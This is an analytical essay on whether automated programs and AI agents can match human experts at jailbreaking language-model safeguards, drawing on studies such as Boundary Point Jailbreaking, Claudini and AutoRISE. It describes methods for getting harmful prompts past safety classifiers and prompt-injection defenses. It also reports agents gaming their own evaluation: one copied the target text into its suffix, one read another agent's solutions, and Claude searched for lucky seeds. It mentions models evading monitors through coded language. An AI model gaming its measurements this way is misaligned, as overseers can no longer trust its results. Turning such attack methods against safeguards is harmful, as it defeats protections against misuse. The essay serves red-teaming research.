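The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost just 2%, probably because the attack leaves the question in plain language and the model can ignore the odd text in front of it.

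Zhu and colleagues also ran the attack against the classifiers then in use on three Claude models. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts through and reduced capability by less than 5%. The next best attack, from a human red-teaming organization, got 84% through on two of the models and reduced capability by 10% to 14%. Some complicated ciphers also got through fairly often, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third.

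This is better evidence for the automated method than the original results alone, because a second team got it working and it still beat the classifiers on newer models months after the first attack. Zhu and colleagues also had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own company's product.

However, they measured capability on harmless multiple-choice questions and assumed that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. Performance fell more on tasks that require more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. A jailbroken model that can answer a question about a laboratory technique may still struggle to carry out a long project.

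### Did the program match the experts?

Whether the program or people need less for the same success depends on whether the budget is measured in money or queries. The program cost far less to run than the $55,000 in prizes for the public test, but it needed more queries than people did. The contestants found one universal jailbreak in about 300,000 chats, and later testers found four in 695,000 queries, or one per 174,000. These attacks targeted different versions, so the figures are only a rough guide, but the program seems to make up for a lack of insight by making more queries.

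Zhu and colleagues tested every attack against the same classifiers, and the program outperformed all the human methods. But it had searched for weaknesses in the deployed classifiers, while the human attacks were a fixed collection, some of them developed against earlier safeguards. The experts might well have closed the gap if they had been allowed to revise their attacks. Overall, the program seems roughly equal to strong human attackers on this kind of target, provided nobody bans its accounts.

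There is much less evidence that automation can break every kind of safeguard that human experts can. The published Boundary Point Jailbreaking attacks on production systems all concern biological misuse, and Davies and colleagues did not try the method on classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot from one query to the next. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent. A developer that tested only with Boundary Point Jailbreaking would have no assurance against an attack like that.

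The program only partly passes the test of working without a human method. No person wrote the text that defeats the classifier, and it is hard to imagine a person writing it. But people invented the search technique and wrote the jailbreak for the underlying model. If developers blocked one passage, the program could search for another without being redesigned. But people would have to redesign it if developers found a way to spoil the measurements it depends on.

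### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Human testers had made little progress against the cybersecurity classifiers before the launch. According to SC Media, participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, both fairly simple. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that UK AISI made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic also used an automated red-teamer that could take 400 turns and backtrack whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier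 models did, but most of the tasks were much simpler than a real cyberattack.

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described the method as multi-agent prompting, which uses several AI agents in the attack. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions.

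Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that the attack had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this is possible with almost any language model and doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

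Both sides could be largely right. The launch announcement lists no classifier for psychological manipulation, so an attacker would only have to overcome the model's refusals on that subject. In a later test, an automated attacker often succeeded on psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1, which makes this part of Pliny's claim easy to believe. An attacker could also get the model to discuss chemistry without obtaining anything useful for a weapon. If some answers came from another model, the fallback to Opus 4.8 would be an obvious explanation, though Anthropic did not say which model wrote them.

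The episode is weak evidence about automated attackers in any case, because Pliny, an expert red-teamer by reputation, chose the target and the approach. The public account doesn't show how much the agents contributed, how many attempts they made, or whether Pliny could have got the same answers alone. Neither screenshots chosen by the attacker nor an internal review by the company under attack can settle these questions.

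### Why Anthropic withdrew the model

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone. In its posts, the company attributed the suspension to something other than Pliny's jailbreak.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut out everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

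As far as the public record shows, people found the weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a newspaper report that Amazon had used "a series of prompts". The Amazon researchers may have automated some of their work, but neither account mentions an automated attacker, and they probably wouldn't have needed one for such a simple request.

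Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its view, the researchers had reached only material that its classifiers block as a precaution, not the dangerous capabilities the classifiers are meant to restrict.

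The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after restoring access follows the same reasoning. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easily it works. The Amazon finding would presumably get that rating. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge its danger but a poor test of the safeguards. Other models could have helped, but the classifiers still failed to block something they were set to block.

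David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology advisory council, said Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak that a trusted partner had reported, and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The Hacker News also cites a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic does not mention such a group in its posts, and it said the government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The posts are clear about the order and the report that preceded it, but the government's full reasons remain unclear.

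Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The company says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only the technique in the Amazon report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a person or program that revised the technique to get around it.

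## Can AI agents invent attack methods, or only run those people designed?

People invented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but a program runs it. With most automated attackers, a person likewise designs the search, the training or the list of strategies, and the program applies it far more often than a person could. Such programs don't replace human expertise, because they still depend on people for each new method.

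An attacker invents a method only if it comes up with the procedure, so producing new text by following someone else's procedure doesn't count. An early version of GPT-Red found a new type of prompt injection, but people had designed the training that led to the discovery. In 2026, several teams asked AI agents to write attack procedures, and the agents improved on published ones, mostly by combining them.

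### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (March 2026, updated November 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a library of more than 30 published attack methods and had them write better ones.

The methods in the library all tackle the same problem. The attacker adds a short suffix to a prompt and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to reply with a chosen text. If that text has T tokens, the attacker tries to minimize the loss

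L = −(1/T) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T],

where each p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the chosen text. A loss of 2.3 means that a typical token gets a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 0.3 means about 74%.

The agents work in a loop called autoresearch, after a program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent reads the existing methods and their scores, writes or edits an algorithm, runs it, looks at the loss and tries again. Each attack has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, so an agent can't get a better score just by computing for longer. In the main comparison the budget was 10¹⁷ operations, enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to process roughly 2.4 million tokens with gradients. Each run used five A100 GPUs, and the agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200.

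An agent could beat the default version of an old method just by adjusting the method's settings. To check for this, Panfilov and colleagues also tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, a standard hyperparameter search program, giving each one 100 trials. This baseline matters most because it shows what tuning can do without an agent.

### Results on models the agents had not used

In one experiment, the chosen text was a random string of tokens. Random strings have nothing to do with safety, so tricks for getting around refusals don't help, and the team removed them from the older methods. The results are therefore a clean comparison of search algorithms but a poor ranking of real attacks. For example, Best-of-N came close to last, though it broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78% of requests in an earlier study.

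The table gives the lowest loss that any method in each group reached on new random strings. The agent in this run was Claude Opus 4.6, and it never used the two models marked as held out.

| Model | Older methods, default settings | Older methods, tuned with Optuna | Claude's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
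| Gemma-2-2B (held out) | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B (held out) | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Best average for a single method | 3.23 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Claude's methods have the best average by a wide margin, but tuned older methods did better on Llama-2-7B, and an untuned method from 2024 beat all of Claude's on Gemma-2-2B. The biggest gain was on Qwen-2.5-7B, the main model in the run, so some of the improvement is probably specific to that model.

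The methods also worked on a quite different task, getting Meta's SecAlign to follow prompt injections. SecAlign is trained to resist them, and Nasr and colleagues had attacked it in 2025. Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction in each of 50 documents telling the model to print one fixed word, then used each method to find a 20-token suffix that would make the model obey. Against the 70B version, the best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 documents, while the best tuned older method succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed their methods on unrelated models, without any prompt injections.

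This is good evidence that the methods are general, but SecAlign was not a strong defense. The search program in the 2025 study had already broken SecAlign in 96% of scenarios without access to its weights, and it had to make an agent take a harmful action, not just print a word.

In a separate experiment, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether content is harmful. They looked for suffixes that would get questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it. The best agent-written method succeeded on up to 80% of the questions, while the existing methods succeeded on less than 50%. Getting a question past the safeguard doesn't mean another model would answer it.

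These leads depend heavily on the baseline. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% against the safeguard model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. That lead has since shrunk from fourfold to about 1.6-fold. For SecAlign, the website of MATS, a research program that supported the work, gives 56% for the best older method, while the current version of the paper gives 82%. The higher baseline reduces the agents' lead from 44 percentage points to 18.

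### How new are the methods?

Panfilov and colleagues say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Claude produced 124 versions in the random-string run, and at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier version.

The most successful idea combined two published techniques. One, ADC, starts with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens at each position of the suffix, adjusts the weights smoothly, and gradually forces each mixture toward a single token. The other, LSGM, rescales the gradients as they pass back through the model so that some pathways count for more. Claude and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, arrived at this combination in separate runs, and their versions differed only in the settings.

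Tuning alone would probably not have found this combination. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ADC had a loss of 8.62 with its default settings and 5.24 after Optuna's 100 trials, while one of Claude's versions of the combination reached 0.41. ADC was also not an obvious choice from the scores, since on its own it ranked only tenth among the older methods. So the agents improved the design itself, even though both parts came from people.

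Claude's most original ideas were ways to get a stalled search moving again. One version scrambled a few tokens once a search had gone too long without progress. Another returned to the best point so far before scrambling. Neither beat the tuned combination in the random-string run. The strongest method from the agents' second attack on the safeguard model did use repeated scrambling and searching, but that has been standard in other kinds of optimization for decades.

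People also usually make progress in this field by recombining existing methods. Of the 33 older methods in the comparison, 11 are named as variants of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which dates from 2023. If "invention" requires a wholly new principle, most of the people who designed these methods didn't invent anything either. By the ordinary standard of a published paper, the agents can already invent methods, but they have not yet produced anything as different from its predecessors as Greedy Coordinate Gradient was, or as Boundary Point Jailbreaking was in 2026.

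Panfilov and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what research agents can do. Their setup made an agent run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea, see where it fails and build intuition. That's a fair point, but no one has yet shown that a more flexible setup would produce more original ideas.

### What happens without the library

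The agents did much worse when the team withheld the library and gave them only Greedy Coordinate Gradient to start from. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, mostly kept tuning that method and made little progress. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that current agents benefit strongly from a curated library even when they can use the internet. Much of the agents' success therefore depends on seven years of human research, collected in the library as working code.

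The choice of agent mattered too. With the full library, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached almost the same loss on new random strings with Qwen-2.5-7B (0.24 and 0.26). GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, and GLM-5.1, at 3.64, did worse than the best tuned older method. The gaps were smaller on SecAlign, where GPT-5.5's best method succeeded 92% of the time. Kimi ran on the $20 subscription, so this kind of research isn't limited to people who can use the most expensive models.

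People also had to step in when agents cheated. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that it could lower the loss by copying the chosen text into the starting suffix, and the team told it to stop. In another run, it found that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, read Claude's solutions and began to build on them. The team restarted that run from an earlier point. After about 95 versions, Claude ran out of real improvements against the safeguard model and began searching for lucky random seeds and starting each attack from the best previous result. This greatly reduced the loss it was optimizing but didn't help on held-out tests. Someone therefore has to check that an agent's new methods are really attacks.

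### What white-box access leaves untested

All of Claudini's winning methods need gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with the model's weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and OpenAI does the same with its leading GPT models. According to the earlier abstract on the MATS site, this white-box setting suits agents well because existing methods give them a strong start and the loss gives them detailed numerical feedback on every change. Panfilov and colleagues did not give their agents the problem that Boundary Point Jailbreaking solved, which was how to measure progress against a classifier that gives almost no feedback.

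Claudini's attacks on SecAlign operate directly on tokens, and some of the winning sequences may turn into different tokens when written as text, so an attacker who can only send text might not be able to deliver them. The experiments also didn't involve account bans or monitoring.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that surviving autoresearch should be the minimum standard for any new defense. This seems right for defenses whose developers can supply the weights, since the test needs few resources and most published defenses have faced much weaker tests. A defense that passed might still fail against an attack that a person devised outside the library.

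Two other studies gave agents only black-box access. *AutoRISE*, in which an agent rewrites the program that generates jailbreaks, tested three levels of freedom for the agent in attacks on GPT-4.1. At each level, the agent started with nine human-designed techniques and ran for 30 rounds. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded in the last 13 rounds.

| What the agent could change | Success per attempt |
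|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings, plus new written strategies | 64% |
| The whole program | 79% |

The agent clearly benefited from being free to write code, which let it create eight new prompt-building techniques and make the program choose techniques according to the subject of the request. But each new technique combines two or more of the original nine, so the pattern is the same as in Claudini. The score that guided the agent rewarded novelty but measured it only by whether the wording differed from that of recent prompts, and changing the wording is much easier than finding a new weakness.

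In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents learn why attacks work. Their targets were Claude Code and Codex, running three open-weight models in sandboxes. Before each attack, one agent wrote down the weakness it expected to exploit and what evidence would disprove its prediction. Another agent then compared the prediction with what happened. The system kept an explanation only if at least three tests confirmed it. One such explanation is that several edits to a codebase, each harmless alone, can together remove a security check.

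The system collected 117 such explanations. It then attempted each of a set of new tasks once, without feedback, and succeeded on 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival program. The attacks published by the benchmarks' creators averaged about 37% on the same tasks and did slightly better than the system on one of the three benchmarks. Some of the explanations also rely on ideas people have long used, such as splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces.

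The study also shows that a high success rate during discovery can be misleading. When Mao and colleagues removed the agent that reviewed the collection every ten rounds, the success rate during discovery fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the success rate on new tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points. Without the reviewer, the system still found attacks that worked but learned much less that it could reuse.

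### Breaking defenses in messy research code

Claudini's agents worked in a tidy environment that researchers had prepared. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents without that help. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses for image classifiers, mostly as the original researchers had left them. For comparison, it also includes 24 defenses from a self-study course, which use similar ideas in code written to be easy to analyze. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to change the images slightly so that the classifier mislabeled them. The agent was counted as breaking a defense if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

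In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. The newest published scores come from the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
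| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Results on the exercises are a poor predictor of success against real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 performed almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

The failures came more from programming problems than from a lack of ideas. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps and recorded where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable so that it could calculate gradients, found a useful direction of attack for 13, and completed the attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had begun any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

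Giving the agents a paper that explained how to break a particular defense did not significantly improve their results. People designed the four steps, which follow the standard human procedure, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can run a known method on unfamiliar code. The second step sometimes requires more, because the agent has to find a differentiable substitute for part of a defense when none is obvious. Nobody measured how many of the 51 defenses a human expert would break under the same conditions.

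These scores are old. The newest model in the public log of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest in the conference version is Opus 4. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, and many of the failures were coding failures, so current agents would probably score far higher than 37%.

In the more recent *Heads of Security* (2026), the developers of a new prompt injection defense for language models had GPT-5.6-Sol run Claudini's loop against it. The agent could read the weights, the gradients and the record of every earlier attempt, and the developers asked it to keep proposing different kinds of algorithm instead of tuning one. The branch that succeeded began with the algorithm Kimi K2.6 had written for Claudini. One agent had therefore built on another agent's method, but that method combined two human ones. The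 developers had also fixed the budget, the test cases and the definition of success in advance so that the agent couldn't win by changing them.

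## Will the human lead shrink as models become more capable?

In AutoAdvExBench, newer agents broke more real defenses than older ones. Better models may not be enough for automated attackers to catch up with people, though, because the targets are improving too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues measured the effects of both attacker and target improvement, and forecast that people will find new models increasingly hard to jailbreak. If they are right, automated attackers could match experts partly because experts get worse results.

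### More than 600 pairs of attackers and targets

The study used 22 open-weight models as attackers and 29 models as targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as physics, law and psychology. The capability gap is the difference between the attacker's ability and the target's on this exam.

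Many of the attackers would normally have refused to take part, so the team fine-tuned them on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Some of the fine-tuned models then began answering the harmful requests themselves instead of attacking the target, so the team also trained them on 1,000 ordinary instructions. No attacker's MMLU-Pro score changed by more than about four percentage points.

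The attackers used up to four methods: PAIR, TAP, a set of persuasive rewrites called PAP, and Crescendo, which leads the target toward the harmful request over several turns. Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The score for each attacker-target pair was the share of requests on which its best method succeeded, according to a judge model not used in the attack.

More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose roughly linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores (rank correlation of at least 0.84). They were also harder targets. The highest success rate against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly beyond that.

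An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in social-science subjects (which here include psychology, health and philosophy) and less strongly with its science and engineering scores. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight, as human con artists do. This is plausible, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly, and the more capable models scored higher in nearly every subject.

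The pattern held up in two further checks. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models predicted attack success against newer closed reasoning models fairly well, and PAIR produced similar trends on ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests.

### The formula and the forecast

To turn the pattern into a forecast, Panfilov and colleagues converted success rates and exam scores to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

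This is 0 when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. On this scale, an improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 counts more than four times as much as one from 0.20 to 0.30. The model is then a straight line:

logit(success) = k × gap + b,

where gap = logit(attacker score) − logit(target score).

The intercept b determines an attacker's success rate against a target of equal ability, and the slope k determines how quickly that rate changes as the gap in ability widens. For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues used k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which they describe as the median trend across the targets. They represented a human red-teamer with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898.

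Suppose this person attacks a model that scores 0.95. The person's score converts to 2.18 and the model's to 2.94, so the gap is about −0.77. The formula gives

logit(success) = 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 ≈ −2.12,

which converts back to a success rate of about 11%. The table gives the results for other targets, along with those for an automated attacker that always has the same score as its target.

| Target's score | Gap for the person | Person's predicted success | Equally capable attacker's predicted success |
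|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.79 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 31% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% | 31% |

The automated attacker overtakes the person once target models score above 0.898, and against a target scoring 0.99 it succeeds on about 45 times as many requests. This happens because the person's success rate falls as targets become more capable, while the automated attacker's holds steady.

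An automated attacker could also match people's success rate because targets had become very robust. If a person and a program each succeeded on 1% of requests, the program would pass the test of equal success, but this result would be less useful because it would be very hard to tell whether the program had full coverage.

### Why the forecast is uncertain

The intercept of −0.79 is hard to reconcile with the study's own results. Panfilov and colleagues published separate fits for 27 targets, four of which the forecast excludes. Of the other 23, 19 have positive intercepts, and the median intercept is +1.23 and the median slope 1.45. With those medians, the person would break 77% of requests against an equal target, 53% against one scoring 0.95, and 9% against one scoring 0.99. Success still falls, but at much higher target scores than the −0.79 intercept implies. The published fits seem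 to cover only two of the attack methods, but that doesn't explain the difference, since adding methods can only raise the best success rate. Panfilov and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The near-zero success rates also depend on measuring the gap in log-odds. Panfilov and colleagues tried a simpler measure, ln(attacker score / target score), which fitted the data slightly better. On that measure, even a perfect target would be only 0.11 ahead of someone who scores 0.898. If the slope is rescaled for this measure and the intercept stays the same, predicted success against a perfect target is still around 25%. The researchers chose log-odds because they expect it to work better for models that score near the top of the exam, but they had too few such models to test this.

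The formula also fits worst for the targets that most resemble future models. The capability gap explained about 80% of the variation in attack success against most of the Qwen2.5 models, but only 29% against OpenAI's o3 and 31% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score of 0.898 is a guess about people, and Panfilov and colleagues give no source for it. Few experts could score that well across physics, law, engineering and history. The Melbourne lawyer who was once the top contestant in Gray Swan's contests might have done quite badly, but that would be weak evidence of their skill at jailbreaking. With a lower score, the formula would predict even less success for people. Someone scoring 0.60 would break only 8% of requests against a model scoring 0.80. The exam is reasonable for comparing language models that use the same attack methods, but poor for comparing those models with people.

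A person can also make more than 25 attempts. The formula predicts success within that small, fixed number, so a low prediction doesn't mean that an expert with a week to try would fail.

### Early Llama models and trained attackers

Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted. For Llama-2-7B, the fitted intercept is −4.15, which means an equally capable attacker would succeed on less than 2% of requests. This separate fit was still poor, with nearly half of the observed success rates falling outside its 95% prediction range.

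Panfilov and colleagues think the cause was safety training. The Llama 2 models tended to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Strong safeguards can therefore make even a weak model hard to attack, so experts could lose ground even if models became no more capable overall. Experts could also gain ground if a developer released a very capable model with weak safeguards.

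Training can also make attackers more successful than the curve predicts. Bullwinkel and colleagues more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's success rate against GPT-4.1 by training it to attack, although the training wasn't meant to improve its general knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss such a jump. They add that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones, which would limit the advantage unless developers retrain the attacker for each new model. GPT-Red may avoid much of this problem because OpenAI trained it against a changing set of defenders.

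Both exceptions, better safeguards and specialized training, make the forecast less reliable. Better safeguards make attacks harder for people and programs alike, but specialized training improves only the program. An automated attacker could therefore overtake people sooner than its MMLU-Pro score suggests.

### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives more direct evidence that people are finding some models harder to break. The institute's experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the difference was almost entirely in the effort needed to find them.

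That is a roughly 40-fold increase, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. If expert time kept rising 40-fold every six months, the next system would take about 280 hours and the one after that more than five years of full-time work. Results from 2026 don't suggest that kind of growth. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which shows that a very capable model can still be quick to break in a dangerous area. This doesn't show that biological safeguards have stopped improving, because companies have generally defended biology better than other subjects.

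GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship model, had similar problems. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the model says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked in long agentic tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI blocked the attacks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

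These figures all measure people alone. UK AISI hasn't published how long an automated attacker would need on the same systems, so the increase in expert time shows that the target got harder but not whether the human lead shrank. If an automated attacker would have needed 20 minutes for the first system and 20 hours for the second, the experts would have gone from being twice as fast to about three times as fast.

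### Are more capable models really harder to attack?

Large competitions with human attackers show only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* compared the success rate per attempt against 13 models with their scores on the GPQA Diamond exam. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks on more capable models tended to succeed slightly less often, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

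Robustness did rise with capability within the Claude family. Opus 4.5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.5, which was more robust than Haiku 4.5. Models in one family presumably have similar safety training, so this comparison is fairer than one between different companies' models. But it covers only three models, and the largest may also have received more safety training.

The UK AI Security Institute used attacks from Gray Swan's larger contest in 2025 and found that capability explained just 9.7% of the variation in robustness. The −0.31 correlation in the later contest corresponds to almost the same share. The institute concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into developing and testing its defenses. It also suggests that capability could make a system easier to attack, because an attacker and a capable model might communicate in a code or language that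 a weaker monitoring model can't read.

These results seem to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found a close relationship between a target's capability and its vulnerability. Differences in study design probably explain most of the discrepancy. Their targets ranged from tiny models to o3, which makes an effect of capability much easier to detect than it is among a handful of leading models. They also left the four early Llama models out of the fit. Finally, they tested jailbreaks, whereas the competitions tested agents, largely with prompt injections. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a harmful request from its user but not much better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions in a marketing email.

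Comparisons among leading models are the more relevant evidence on whether people will lose their lead, since experts test these models. The comparisons give little reason to expect that capability alone will stop human attackers from succeeding. In talks on UK AISI's work, Davies likewise credits dedicated engineering for models becoming harder to break. OpenAI's newest models fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness.

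### Why the lead might be temporary

Few researchers have published forecasts about automated and human red-teaming. Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective and automated red-teaming to become the key tool for future evaluations. They also cite a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI systems eventually become impossible to jailbreak, but note that it offers no empirical evidence. Neither forecast gives a date by which automated attackers will match experts on well-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the trends it reports are not a forecast.

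The human lead may be temporary, because AI is improving quickly at other expert work. UK AISI found that the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40% by mid-2025. The length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could handle was doubling roughly every eight months. Models were also getting more persuasive, which would help an attacker if Panfilov and colleagues are right that social skills are important.

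Recent progress in finding software vulnerabilities is probably the closest parallel. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could run research campaigns lasting several days but lacked the judgment to decide which leads deserved more work and to turn crashes into working exploits. Expert red-teamers need similar judgment to recognize when a partly successful jailbreak is worth pursuing. Sol's seemingly fundamental limit had largely disappeared in the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

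This parallel has an important weakness. A program can check whether an exploit runs, but it rarely gets such clear feedback on a jailbreak.

Automated attacks are also cheaper, at least against weak targets. The nonprofit FAR.AI broke down known jailbreaks into simple components and built a program that combines them automatically. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of using this program to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested, or $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300, which is still less than many experts would charge for a day's work.

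But the program found no universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The experts in *Render Before Reading* cost about $139 an hour, so $14,000 would pay for roughly 100 hours of their time. UK AISI's experts broke an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, so people may still be cheaper against a strong target.

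The human lead could shrink quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the cost of developing a model with a given level of ability has fallen fast, while the cost of experts' time shows no similar trend. Companies can also copy programs and run them in parallel, which they can't do with people. A few people found the most powerful attacks in the 2025 prompt injection contest. A developer with a program as inventive as one of those people could run a thousand copies of it the same day.

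Running many copies of an automated attacker in parallel helps only if some of the attempts make measurable progress, which is harder to achieve against language models than against image classifiers.

### Why the lead might last

People have found several kinds of jailbreak that automated methods did not find on their own. Panfilov and colleagues give three examples: spreading an attack over several turns, putting a harmful question in the past tense, and splitting a forbidden request into pieces. Once discovered, these techniques worked on many models, and automated attackers could copy them. Nasr and colleagues argue that new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity, and Dheekonda thinks people are still better at subtle attacks and unfamiliar targets.

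But programs also find attacks that people miss. Panfilov and colleagues note that human red-teamers often fail to find the unnatural inputs that white-box methods discover. Boundary Point Jailbreaking found such an input without the model's weights. This suggests that people and programs are good at finding different kinds of attacks, and it doesn't show that people will always be the main source of new ones. The agents that improved on published methods in Claudini and AutoRISE still built mostly on human ideas, but researchers have been running such experiments for less than a year.

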